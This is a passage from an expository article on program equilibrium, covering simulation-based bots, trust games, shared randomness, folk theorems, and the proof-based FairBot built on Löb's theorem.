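With ε = 0.1, a program that is always greedy earns 0.90, one that is fair 90% of the time earns 4.91, and one that is always fair earns 5. Always being fair is best whenever ε is at most 0.2. This threshold comes from the repeated game, where one act of greed gains 4 but loses 5 in the next round if there is one. Another round happens with probability 1 − ε, so greed doesn't pay off when 5(1 − ε) is at least 4. Player 1 gets 4 when player 2 is fair and could get only 3 by keeping the money. Player 1's bot and a program that is always fair therefore form a program equilibrium,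 with payoffs of 4 and 5.

Cooper and colleagues analyse a version in which the money only doubles, to $6. A fair player 2 still returns $4 and keeps $2. A greedy player 2 still gains an extra $4 but now loses only $2 in the next round, so the same rule no longer deters greed. With ε = 0.1, player 2 does best by being fair about 69% of the time, which earns $2.34, compared with $2 for always being fair.

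In the repeated game, player 2 could do better still, averaging 3.16 per round by being greedy whenever player 1 is about to send and fair whenever player 1 is about to keep. Being fair costs player 2 nothing when player 1 keeps, because there is no money to return. Player 2's program cannot time its greedy actions this way, because its real action is independent of the simulated action that player 1's bot responds to. Player 1's bot therefore loses less than the repeated-game strategy it came from.

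A harsher strategy would solve the problem in the repeated game. If player 1 kept the money in every round after a single act of greed, player 2 could either take 6 once and get nothing afterwards, or take 2 per round for an average of 1/ε rounds. Player 2 would do at least as well by being fair whenever ε was at most 1/3. But no ε-grounded π-bot can carry out this strategy.

### Strategies that need a longer memory

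*Grim trigger* permanently punishes a single defection, so a player using it has to know whether the opponent has ever defected. The ε-grounded π-bot's reply depends only on the opponent's last simulated action. If the opponent defects in one round and cooperates in the next, the bot replies as though the defection had never happened.

Win-stay, lose-switch also cannot be converted this way. A player using it repeats their last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so the bot would need to know its own previous move as well as the opponent's.

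The bot also can't test its opponent. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld suggested that a player of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma who isn't sure whether the opponent is strategic could play tit for tat but defect in, say, round 20 to see what happens. If the opponent kept cooperating, it would look like CooperateBot, and the player could start to exploit it. To do this, the player has to count rounds and remember the result of the test, but the bot distinguishes only between the first round and all later ones.

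The short memory also rules out some equilibria in which a player's actions should vary. Cooper and colleagues give another trust game, in which player 2 takes $4 of the doubled money when greedy and $2 when charitable. The players might want player 1 to always send and player 2 to be greedy half the time, which gives each of them $3 on average. With a one-step rule, player 1 can't punish extra greed without also punishing the greed they agreed on. In the repeated game, player 2 could be charitable in odd rounds and greedy in even ones, and player 1 could then punish player 2 only for being greedy in an odd round.

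### Why the program cannot run more simulations

Running several simulations, for example one of the opponent and one of the program itself, does not solve this problem if both players do it, because new simulations start faster than old ones end.

Suppose each run makes its opening move with probability ε and otherwise starts two more runs. With ε = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 others on average. Those start 3.24 between them, and the tenth level has about 357. Let h be the probability that a run halts. It halts if it makes its opening move, or if both of the runs it starts halt, so

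h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

This equation has two solutions, h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below 1/2, the probability of halting is at most ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1, the programs halt at most one time in nine, and a smaller ε lowers this limit further.

More generally, they prove that such programs sometimes fail to halt if each run starts more than one other run on average. The ε-grounded π-bot starts 1 − ε on average, so it can add a second simulation only occasionally. Raising ε to 1/2 would stop the number of runs from growing, but the program would then make its opening move half the time without simulating its opponent. The programs in the next section can run many simulations and respond to a whole history because they control the random numbers that the simulated programs receive.

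A program can safely run two simulations of its opponent if the opponent runs none. In the trust game with doubled money, Cooper and colleagues have player 1 run player 2's program twice, with independent random numbers, and send the money only if player 2 is fair both times. If player 2 is fair with probability x, its expected payoff is x²(6 − 4x), which increases with x and reaches 2 at x = 1, so complete fairness is now a best reply. Player 2 can submit a program that is fair without simulating anyone, so both programs halt.

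## Simulation with three or more players, with and without shared randomness

In a three-player game, the obvious extension of the ε-grounded FairBot makes its opening move with probability ε and otherwise runs both opponents' programs. If all three players submit such programs, most runs start two more, which is the same branching problem that a second simulation caused in two-player games.

### Why simulating both opponents fails

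The limit from the previous section applies here too: when ε is below 1/2, the programs halt with probability at most ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues prove this with a recursion. If f(t) is the probability that a program halts with at most t levels of nested runs, then f(0) = ε and

f(t) = ε + (1 − ε)f(t − 1)².

If f(t − 1) is at most ε/(1 − ε), then f(t) is at most ε + ε²/(1 − ε), which equals ε/(1 − ε). Because f(t) also increases with t and can't converge to a lower value, its limit is ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, the first four values are 0.1, 0.109, 0.1107 and 0.1110.

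More players make this slightly worse. With three opponents to simulate, the square in the formula becomes a cube, and the limit at ε = 0.1 falls to 0.101. The program then almost never halts unless it chooses its own move without simulating anyone.

### Copying one player at random

In some games, simulating one opponent is enough. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player dilemma in which each player who cooperates gives 1 point to everyone, including themselves, and each player who defects keeps 2 points. Everyone gets 3 points if all cooperate and 2 if all defect, but a lone defector gets 4.

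Each player can submit a program that cooperates with probability ε and otherwise picks one of the other two players at random, runs that player's program and copies the result. Each run starts at most one other, so the programs halt. If player 1 switches to a program that defects with probability q, the other two will each defect with some probability p. Player 2's program runs player 1's with probability (1 − ε)/2 and player 3's with the same probability, so

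p = (1 − ε)q/2 + (1 − ε)p/2, which gives p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

Player 1 gains q by defecting and loses 2p because the others cooperate less. If ε is at most 1/3, the loss is at least as large as the gain, so the three programs are an equilibrium. At ε = 0.1, a player who always defects earns 2.36 instead of 3. The players could also simulate each other in a ring, with player 1 copying player 2, player 2 copying player 3 and player 3 copying player 1. This is an equilibrium for ε up to about 0.38.

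Both schemes work because defecting punishes everyone, so nobody needs to know who defected first. In another of their games, the punishment has to fall on a particular player. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 points to all three players, or defect, which gives the defector 8. Player 1 can punish player 2 by transferring 3 of player 2's points to player 3, punish player 3 by doing the reverse, or do nothing. Everyone gets 6 if players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 punishes no one. The table shows what happens when player 2 defects.

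| Response to player 2's defection | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Player 1 punishes player 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Player 3 defects | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Both of these | 0 | 5 | 11 |

Only the combined response brings player 2 below 6. But if player 3 defects in response to player 2, player 1 has to tell two defectors apart. Suppose player 1's program tosses a coin to decide whom to simulate and punishes that player if they defect. When ε is small and player 2 always defects, player 3 nearly always defects too, so player 1 punishes each of them about half the time. The two punishments cancel out on average, and player 2 earns about 8.

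Changing the odds of the coin doesn't help. To deter player 2, player 1's probability of simulating player 2 would have to exceed its probability of simulating player 3 by at least two-thirds, and deterring player 3 would require the reverse.

### Choosing the depth before simulating

Cooper and colleagues avoid the branching problem by having each program determine how deep its simulations will go before it starts any of them. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as input, so a program that runs another can choose which numbers to pass on.

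In the first version, all the submitted programs can read the same list, r₀, r₁, r₂, .... This list is the *shared randomness*, and the program that uses it is the correlated ε-grounded π-bot.

```
correlated ε-grounded π-bot(all programs, shared numbers):
    T = how many shared numbers come before the first one below ε
    for t = 1 to T:
        run every player's program on the shared numbers,
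            with the first T + 1 − t of them removed
        record their actions as step t
    play π's response to steps 1 to T
```

Take ε = 0.1 and a shared list that begins 0.71, 0.28, 0.55, 0.03, 0.40. The fourth number is the first below 0.1, so T = 3.

| Run | List it receives | Steps it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.03, 0.40, … | none |
| Step 2 | 0.55, 0.03, 0.40, … | 1 |
| Step 3 | 0.28, 0.55, 0.03, 0.40, … | 1 and 2 |
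| The match itself | 0.71, 0.28, 0.55, 0.03, 0.40, … | 1, 2 and 3 |

Every simulated program receives a shorter list than the program simulating it, so simulations nest at most T deep, however many programs each run starts. A program can therefore simulate all its opponents and itself at every earlier step. The rule π can use the whole history, which makes grim trigger and win-stay, lose-switch possible.

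A program can't determine from its list whether it is in a simulation, because a random list with its first few numbers removed looks like any other random list. Similarly, players in a repeated game can't tell whether the current round is the last.

All the real programs read the same list, so they are at the same step of the same imaginary repeated game. Payoffs therefore match those of the repeated game for any underlying game, which was not true of the simpler two-player bots. If all players but one submit correlated π-bots with the same ε, and the remaining player submits any program that halts against them, each player's expected payoff is ε times their expected total payoff in the repeated game.

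The programs also halt if the players choose different values of ε, because every program stops simulating by the time the list reaches a number below all of them. But as Oesterheld told Filan, the outcome then no longer corresponds to an ordinary repeated game, because each player has a different probability of ending it.

### Storing the results

The programs halt with probability 1, but they repeat a lot of work. With three players, a run at step 4 starts three runs at each of steps 1, 2 and 3. The runs at step 3 start more runs at steps 1 and 2, and so on. In total, a program with T earlier steps sets off 4^T − 1 runs. When ε = 0.1, T averages 9, and a program with T = 9 sets off 262,143 runs.

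Most of these runs are repeats, because three programs and nine shortened lists give only 27 different runs. A program can store the result of each run and look it up instead of repeating the run, a technique called *memoization*.

Without storing results, the average number of runs at ε = 0.1 is infinite, because each extra step is only 0.9 times as likely as the one before but makes the number of runs about four times as large. Cooper and colleagues prove that storing results makes the average running time finite. It then grows no faster than some fixed power of 1/ε, provided the rule π itself runs quickly.

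### Screening private randomness

Each program also has a private list of random numbers. A program can't read the other players' private lists, so it passes its own list to the programs it simulates. If a simulated action depended on private numbers, different players' simulations could produce different actions for the same step, and their histories would no longer agree.

The correlated π-bot prevents this by *screening*. If a simulated program reads its private numbers, the bot records a special mark instead of the program's action. Every player's history then contains the same mark, and the rule π can prescribe a punishment for it. The bot checks whether a program reads the private numbers because Rice's theorem rules out a general test of whether the program's action depends on them.

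Filan thought it would be hard to get players to agree to punish someone for using private randomness. Oesterheld called this a reasonable point and said that the harm from private randomness depends on the game. If there are 20 resources and a thief picks one at random, the others may need to know which one the thief will pick to stop the theft.

He also gave an example in which privacy is useful. If a player must choose a password using the shared numbers, the other programs can work it out and could use it to log in, but they could also be designed to punish any program that does.

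### The folk theorem and the three pirates

With shared randomness, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players. It covers any payoffs that the players could achieve on average, including by choosing their actions jointly at random, as long as every player gets more than their minimax value. For any such payoffs, some set of correlated π-bots with a common ε gives them in equilibrium. Tennenholtz's theorem covers a similar range of payoffs, but his programs compare texts, while correlated π-bots respond only to what the other programs do.

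The proof uses grim trigger. The players agree on a sequence of actions with the right average payoffs, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to its minimax value in every later step. Departing can bring a gain in one step, but it brings a loss in each later step. There are (1 − ε)/ε later steps on average, so the total loss is larger than the gain if ε is small enough. The punishing players may need their private random numbers, since the punished player could predict any choice based on the shared ones.

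The authors illustrate the theorem with a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer, with these results:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If one or more defect and fewer than two hire lawyers, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each (or 14 for a single defector), and everyone else gets 0.
- If exactly one pirate hires a lawyer and the others cooperate, that pirate gets 9 and the others get 10.
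- If two or more hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the remaining pirate does.

Two pirates can therefore limit the third to 9 points by both hiring lawyers. Suppose each pirate cooperates as long as everyone has always cooperated, and otherwise hires a lawyer. A pirate who defects in the match itself gains 4 points. If a pirate defects in an earlier step, the other two hire lawyers in the match and the defector loses at least 1 point. At ε = 0.1, there are on average nine later steps for each step in which a pirate might defect, so a defector loses at least 9 points for every 4 gained. The rule is an equilibrium for any ε up to 1/5.

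Oesterheld has mixed feelings about results like this. He pointed out to Filan that a folk theorem, which game theorists often see as good news, also covers many bad outcomes, including some in which a player gets barely more than under the worst punishment.

### Where the shared numbers come from

The players could create shared randomness themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player include a random string of bits, called a seed, in their program. The programs combine the seeds and generate the shared list from the result. One way to combine them is bit by bit, recording a 1 wherever an odd number of the seeds have a 1. The result is then completely random as long as at least one player chose a seed at random, so no player can bias it alone.

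However, a finite seed can produce only finitely many lists, so there is a maximum time step. A program at that step could infer that it was not in a simulation and safely defect. The authors hope that long seeds would make the step too hard to find and the possible gain negligible, but they leave this for later work.

Filan raised a different concern, that the players would have to agree on a public source of random numbers and a way to turn them into a time step, and there are many of each. Oesterheld accepted that this is a disadvantage of the new method compared with the simple ε-grounded π-bot. If the players use different sources, their programs still halt, but the result is the same as without shared randomness.

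### Without shared randomness

The uncorrelated ε-grounded π-bot is almost the same program, but it uses a private list both to set its time step and to run the simulations. All players respond to the same history within one program's simulations, but that history may differ from the one in another program's simulations, which use different numbers.

Oesterheld described to Filan how simulation without shared randomness can go wrong when two players try to punish a third, Alice. In one program's simulations, Alice defects and the other two respond together, so the program punishes her in the match. But in the other program's simulations everyone cooperates, so it cooperates. The first program's punishment may have no effect unless the second punishes Alice too.

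Pirate 1 can take advantage of this. Suppose the three pirates submit uncorrelated π-bots that always cooperate with each other. Pirate 1 then switches to a program that finds the first number below ε on its list and defects if the number after it is below 3/4. In the list 0.71, 0.28, 0.55, 0.03, 0.40, the first number below ε is 0.03 and the number after it is 0.40, so the program defects.

Those two numbers, 0.03 and 0.40, stay in the list however many of the earlier ones a simulation removes. In any one program's simulations, pirate 1 therefore defects at every step or at none, so running more steps doesn't improve the chance of seeing pirate 1 defect. Pirates 2 and 3 each find a defection at most three-quarters of the time, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 does in the match.

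If pirates 2 and 3 respond to a defection by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 then gets 9. With at most one lawyer, it gets 14 with probability 3/4 and 10 with probability 1/4, an average of 13. Its overall average is 10.75. If pirates 2 and 3 respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 gets 14 whenever it defects, 10 when all three cooperate, which happens one time in 64, and nothing otherwise. Its average is then about 10.66.

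Cooper and colleagues show that the punishers do no better by mixing the two punishments than by using the better one. Pirate 1 therefore gains by deviating no matter what the others do, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

The probability of defecting can be neither too high nor too low. A pirate who always defects faces two lawyers almost every time and gets only slightly more than 9. Defection by the others effectively punishes a pirate who rarely defects, because it usually comes when that pirate is cooperating and would otherwise get 10. A pirate who defects with any probability from 0.7 to 0.88 beats both punishments.

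More generally, a player can deviate with probability q so that each opponent detects it with probability at most q. When q is small, the deviation and the punishment rarely happen in the same match. Deviating is therefore profitable unless the punishments lower the payoff of a player who is behaving as agreed by at least as much as an unpunished deviation raises it.

### When each payoff is a sum

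The punishments don't need to be coordinated if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players, because each punishment then lowers the deviator's payoff by the same amount whatever the others do. For such games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared randomness. It covers all payoffs that the players can achieve by choosing their actions independently and that are above their minimax values.

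The theorem applies to both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the game in which player 1 has to know who defected first. Because the new bots simulate the whole history, player 1's program can find the first step with a defection and punish the player responsible. The other players' programs defect once anyone has defected.

If player 2 defects with probability q, it gains 5q. Player 1 and player 3 each respond with probability at least q(1 − ε), and player 2 loses three points for each response. Player 2 therefore has no net gain from defecting if ε is at most 1/6.

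Filan had suspected that a program might mistake a punisher for the original offender when the players' simulations differ. Oesterheld thought this would not be a problem, because a program that simulates a punisher also simulates the earlier step the punisher is responding to. The difficulty in the pirate game is that the real programs don't punish together.

### Longer memory and extra samples in the trust games

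Using the full history helps even with two players. In the trust game where player 2 takes either $4 or $2 of the doubled money, a one-step rule cannot allow player 2 to take $4 half the time and still punish taking it more often.

Uncorrelated π-bots can use the solution from the repeated game, in which player 2 is charitable in odd steps and greedy in even ones. Player 1 keeps the money if player 2 was greedy in the latest step and that step was odd, and otherwise sends it. At ε = 0.1, player 1 averages $3.05 and player 2 averages $2.95. An always-greedy program for player 2 would average only $2.11.

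Memory doesn't help in the other trust game with doubled money, in which a fair player 2 keeps $2 and a greedy one keeps all $6. If player 2 is greedy 10% of the time, an uncorrelated π-bot detects this at most 10% of the time, so player 2 averages at least $2.16, more than the $2 it would get by always being fair. So no pair of uncorrelated π-bots can keep player 1 always sending and player 2 always fair.

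Running player 2's program twice with independent random numbers, as described earlier, works because it nearly doubles player 1's chance of detecting occasional greed. A program that is greedy 10% of the time passes both checks only 81% of the time and earns $1.94.

Cooper and colleagues sketch a way to take extra samples even when every player simulates. A program could take several independent samples of each opponent at an earlier time step, since the nesting would still have a fixed maximum depth. Different players could also draw their time steps from different distributions. They describe what they expect such programs to achieve but do not prove it.

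One of their examples shows why the distributions might matter. A government gains slightly by becoming a dictatorship, and each of 99 citizens gains by evading taxes as long as the government remains a democracy. If every player's time step follows a geometric distribution, programs that only simulate cannot sustain a democracy in which everyone pays taxes, even if each player has a different ε. But their impossibility theorem doesn't rule out this outcome if the government is at the first step 80% of the time and each citizen is at the second step 99% of the time.

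### The limit for programs that only simulate

The pirates cannot sustain full cooperation without shared randomness, even with a more elaborate simulation scheme. Cooper and colleagues call a program *simulationist* if it uses the submitted programs only by running them, and runs them only against submitted programs or other simulationist programs. The second condition prevents a program from learning about an opponent's text indirectly. Without it, a program could run an opponent such as an ε-grounded FairBot against a program that compares texts. The FairBot would usually copy the result of the comparison, revealing something about its own code.

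The authors prove a general limit on simulationist programs, excluding those that deliberately run forever when they detect a deviation. They define a program's time step as the greatest depth of nested runs it sets off with a given list of random numbers. A player can switch to a program that measures this time step and deviates only when it is at least some value d. An opponent's simulations can reveal the deviation only if the opponent's own time step is at least d + 1.

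In the pirate game, the argument goes as follows:

1. Choose the largest d for which pirate 1's depth is at least d with probability 3/4 or more. Let pirate 1 defect in exactly those cases.
2. Punishing by defecting fails, because pirate 1 still gets 14 at least three-quarters of the time, an average of at least 10.5. The others must therefore hire lawyers.
3. Lawyers work only if both pirates hire them. Even if pirate 3 always does, pirate 2 must do so at least three-quarters of the time to stop pirate 1 from gaining. Pirate 2's depth must therefore be at least d + 1 with probability 3/4 or more.
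4. Now let pirate 2 defect whenever its depth is at least d + 1. By the same argument, pirate 1's depth must be at least d + 2 with probability 3/4 or more. This contradicts the choice of d as the largest such value.

Simulationist programs without shared randomness therefore can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. It is still unclear how much they can reach in two-player games. The authors show that this limit does not rule out a large class of efficient outcomes in which both players get more than their minimax values, but they don't know whether such programs can reach all of them.

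Oesterheld still counted this among the open questions when he spoke to Filan in February 2026. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), which is more recent, covers only program games with two players.

### Joint simulation and conditional disclosure

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give the players a shared device that simulates their whole interaction and shows all of them the result before they act. The simulated players have the same device, and each time there is a small chance, say 1%, that it does not run another simulation.

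With the recursive device, players can never be sure that their own choice is real rather than simulated. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the game is then equivalent to a repeated game for any number of players, so the usual folk theorem applies. A single simulation, with none nested inside it, would not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because players who had just watched it would know that their own choice was real and would defect. If the device had a fixed maximum depth, the game would be equivalent to one with a known maximum number of rounds, and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma would unravel.

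In their example, Alice and Bob each want to donate to a charity if the other does too. Each gives a trusted third party, Cecile, a program that takes the list of simulated donations and outputs an amount up to $100,000. Cecile runs the recursion and donates the final amounts. The correlated π-bots do much the same without Cecile, because each program runs its own simulations and the shared numbers keep these consistent.

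DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, had already used correlated stopping for a different purpose. They study games in which players can disclose private information and prove that it is true. In one example, a country with a strong army could avoid a war by letting a rival inspect the army, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the rival could attack. The country therefore keeps its strength secret, and the two go to war. A program can solve this by disclosing the information only if the other side's program will keep to a peaceful agreement.

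To make such programs halt with several players, DiGiovanni and Clifton use a shared random device that stops all the simulations at the same depth. If the device doesn't stop a program immediately, the program simulates every opponent once. It carries out the agreed plan if they all do, and otherwise punishes the player who deviated. As Cooper and colleagues point out, one simulation of each opponent is enough because the programs output the exact probabilities of their actions. The π-bots get only one action from each run, so a single run can't show whether an opponent always cooperates or only usually does.

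## Cooperating on a proof: FairBot and Löb's theorem

One can often prove what a program will output without running it. For example, a short proof by induction shows that the first n odd numbers add up to n², so a program that adds up the first million odd numbers will output a trillion. The proof would be just as short for a billion numbers. Similarly, a program playing the Prisoner's Dilemma can search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

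Vladimir Slepnev described such a program in a 2010 forum post, according to Patrick LaVictoire, one of Barasz's co-authors. Slepnev also proved, in an unpublished draft, that two such programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues reproduced his proof with his permission in their 2014 paper, where they call the program FairBot. The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

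### Proofs in Peano arithmetic

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a formal theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms give the basic rules of counting, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it.

A formal proof in PA is a finite list of formulas. Each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule, such as the rule that P and "if P then Q" together give Q. The proof establishes the last formula. For example, we can prove that 1 + 1 = 2. If s(x) is the number after x, then 1 is s(0) and 2 is s(s(0)). Two of the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y). The second gives s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0) + 0), and the first gives s(0) + 0 = s(0), so s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0)), which is 1 + 1 = 2.

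Checking a proof takes no insight, so a computer can do it. A computer can also search for a proof of a given statement by checking every possible text in order of length. The search will eventually find a proof if one exists, and otherwise it will never end.

### How arithmetic can express provability

The formulas of PA are about numbers, but a text can be treated as a number too, just as a computer file is one long string of binary digits. Checking a proof is then a calculation on a number, and PA has formulas for every calculation a computer can carry out. One of these formulas means that some number encodes a PA proof of the statement P. It is usually written □P and read "P is provable".

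The same coding lets PA express claims about programs. "Program p cooperates when it reads program q" means that some number encodes a complete run of p on the text of q, ending in cooperation.

P and □P are different statements. If P is "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot", P is about an action in a game, while □P is about the existence of a certain text. Three facts connect provability inside and outside the theory. Logicians call them the provability conditions, and they hold for all statements P and Q:

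1. If PA proves P, then PA proves □P. Given an actual proof of P, PA can verify the calculation that checks it.
2. PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q), where the arrow means "if … then". Someone who has a proof of P → Q and a proof of P can join them and add Q as a last line.
3. PA proves □P → □□P. This is the first condition again, but now as a theorem of PA itself.

If PA is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements, then □P → P is true for every P. But PA can't prove most statements of this form, so we can't add a fourth condition that it proves them all.

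### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem says exactly which ones PA can prove:

**If PA proves □C → C, then PA proves C.**

Critch (2016) illustrates the theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote. Proving in PA that "if PA proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true" would be enough to prove the hypothesis itself, even though the quoted statement sounds harmless.

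The proof uses a sentence L that means "if this sentence is provable, then C". The diagonal lemma supplies one. It does for formulas what quining does for programs, and it guarantees a sentence L for which PA proves that L is equivalent to □L → C. Now suppose that PA proves □C → C. Then PA also proves each of the following lines:

1. L → (□L → C). This is half of the equivalence that defines L.
2. □L → □(□L → C). This follows from line 1 by the first two provability conditions.
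3. □L → (□□L → □C). This applies the second condition to the right-hand side of line 2.
4. □L → □□L. This is the third condition.
5. □L → □C, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → C, from line 5 and the assumption that □C → C.
7. L, because line 6 is what L means.
8. □L, from line 7 by the first condition.
9. C, from lines 6 and 8.

If L were about truth instead of provability, as in "if this sentence is true, then C", similar reasoning would prove any C, which is a paradox. With provability, line 6 needs the assumption that PA proves □C → C, so the reasoning only proves those C for which this holds.

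As Demski (2025) notes in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, people usually take Löb's theorem as a negative result about what a theory can prove. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If C is a false statement such as 0 = 1, then □C → C means that PA does not prove 0 = 1, i.e. that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent. FairBot depends on the same theorem for a positive result, the existence of a proof that two programs cooperate.

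### FairBot

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves that opponent(this program) = cooperate: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

FairBot has no limit on the length of the proofs it considers. No computer can carry out the last line as it stands, because a search that finds no proof never ends. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating players as formulas of arithmetic. A player cooperates if its formula is true of the opponent's code and defects if it is false. One can also think of FairBot as an ordinary program that searches forever unless it finds a proof, in a game that counts running forever as defection. Slepnev's 2010 version only searched proofs up to a fixed length, so it always halted.

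FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, because CooperateBot's code contains no other action and PA therefore proves that it cooperates. FairBot defects against DefectBot if PA is consistent. It also defects against CliqueBot, because PA can prove that CliqueBot's text differs from FairBot's and that CliqueBot therefore defects.

### The argument that two FairBots wait forever

Two FairBots can cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it proves that the other will. Critch explains why it is wrong to argue that each proof must wait for the other, so that both searches fail and both programs defect.

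FairBot never runs its opponent, so the argument doesn't apply to it as it would to two plain simulators, each of which has to wait for the other's run to end. FairBot checks texts in order of length to see whether any is a proof, and this search doesn't depend on how far the other program has got. If there is a proof a million characters long that both programs cooperate, each search will find it after a finite time, even if the other computer is switched off.

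The outcome depends on whether such a proof exists. One can prove things about FairBot's search without running it. The code alone is enough to prove that FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. Löb's theorem turns a conditional statement of this kind into an unconditional one.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Suppose first that both players submit the same text. Let C be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

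1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □C → C. If there is a proof that the opponent cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and here the opponent is FairBot.
2. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

Since a proof of C exists, each program finds one and cooperates. C is equivalent to □C, the statement that C is provable. Leon Henkin had asked whether such sentences are provable, and Löb's 1955 paper showed that they are.

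Barasz and colleagues call it a "tidy logical accident" that this version deals with a single statement. If two players write their own FairBots, perhaps in different programming languages, there are two statements to prove. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B be "the second program cooperates with the first". PA then proves each of these lines:

1. □B → A and □A → B, by the definitions of the two programs.
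2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of "A and B" becomes a proof of A, or of B, with one extra line.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

This proof uses only line 1, which describes how each program responds to a proof. It doesn't compare the programs' texts, so it still works if someone rewrites FairBot, translates it or adds comments, as long as PA can prove that the new text follows the same rule.

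The proof also works for larger groups. Suppose each of three programs cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other two cooperate. If PA proves that all three cooperate, then each program's condition is met, so all three cooperate. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that all three cooperate, and they do. One proof covers all the players, so the branching problem of simulation doesn't arise.

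### Why the outcome is not mutual defection

Löb's theorem shows that the proof two FairBots need in order to cooperate exists, although mutual defection seems to fit their rules equally well. If neither A nor B had a proof, both would defect without breaking their rules. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) describes mutual defection as a circle of suspicion, in which each player defects because the other might defect. The rules of two plain simulators leave the outcome open in the same way, but whether the FairBots' proof exists is a question of arithmetic with a definite answer.

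The same argument doesn't prove that both programs defect. With defection in place of cooperation, its third line would be that if PA proves that both programs defect, then both defect. But each program defects only if PA has no proof that the other cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that the other program cooperates as well as that it defects, and the first program would find the proof of cooperation and cooperate. Ruling this out requires the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove. The third line is therefore not a theorem of PA, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

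The two outcomes differ because of what Barasz and colleagues call the "positive criterion for action". FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and PA can prove that FairBot cooperates in that case. FairBot defects only when the search fails, and PA can never prove that a search will fail. If the programs instead cooperated by default and defected on finding a proof of defection, the same reasoning would lead them both to defect.

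Even the match against DefectBot shows this limit. FairBot defects there, but PA can't prove it, because it would have to prove that PA contains no proof of "DefectBot cooperates". PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that DefectBot cooperates would make PA inconsistent. PA+1, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, can therefore prove that FairBot defects.

### Safety, and the best reply to FairBot

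FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true, because FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates. An inconsistent theory would prove every statement, so a FairBot that used one would cooperate with every opponent, including DefectBot.

Consistency is enough when the opponent halts. Suppose an opponent halts and defects. Its run has finitely many steps, so PA can verify them and prove that the opponent defects. If PA also proved that the opponent cooperates, PA would be inconsistent. Soundness matters for opponents that never halt, because they have no finite run for PA to verify.

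A pair of FairBots is therefore a program equilibrium. To earn more than 3, a player would have to defect while the other player's FairBot cooperates, which never happens. A second FairBot earns 3, so no program does better. In a later version of the work, LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) emphasise that agents of this type reach cooperation in equilibrium "without any prior coordination", whereas earlier constructions needed the programs to be identical or nearly so.

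Unlike the ε-grounded FairBot, FairBot loses nothing to DefectBot. Both programs cooperate with CooperateBot and so score one point less than they would by defecting. PrudentBot is a proof-based program designed to gain that point.

FairBot can also defect against an opponent that cooperates, if that cooperation can't be proved. In the version where players are formulas, consider a player that cooperates exactly when PA is consistent. Assuming that PA is consistent, this player always cooperates, but PA can't prove it, so FairBot defects. FairBot gets 4 points and the other player gets 0, which is a reason to choose a formula whose cooperation is easier to prove.

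### Programs that use different proof systems

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different theories. Suppose the first program uses a theory T₁ and the second uses T₂, and both theories contain the axioms of PA. Anything PA proves is then provable in both T₁ and T₂, and PA can prove this. So if PA proves B, T₁ also proves B, and the first program cooperates. PA can therefore prove □B → A, and similarly □A → B, where the box still means provability in PA. These are the two statements the earlier proof started from, so both programs cooperate.

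According to Barasz and colleagues, the general condition is that there is a common theory for which Löb's theorem holds. Its theorems must all be provable in each program's own theory, and the common theory must be able to prove that they are.

The two theories may even contradict each other. One of the paper's examples pairs PA+1 with PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Both searches still find the proof that the two FairBots cooperate, because it uses only the axioms of PA.

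A FairBot that uses the second of these theories can be exploited. By Gödel's theorem, the theory is consistent if PA is, but it isn't sound, because one of its axioms is the false statement that PA proves 0 = 1. An opponent can search for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA and cooperate only if it finds one. The theory proves that this opponent will cooperate, so FairBot cooperates. The opponent searches forever, and if endless running counts as defection, FairBot gets 0. FairBots need only a shared core of axioms to cooperate with each other, but a FairBot's whole theory must be sound to protect it from exploitation.

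### Should FairBot defect at the last moment?

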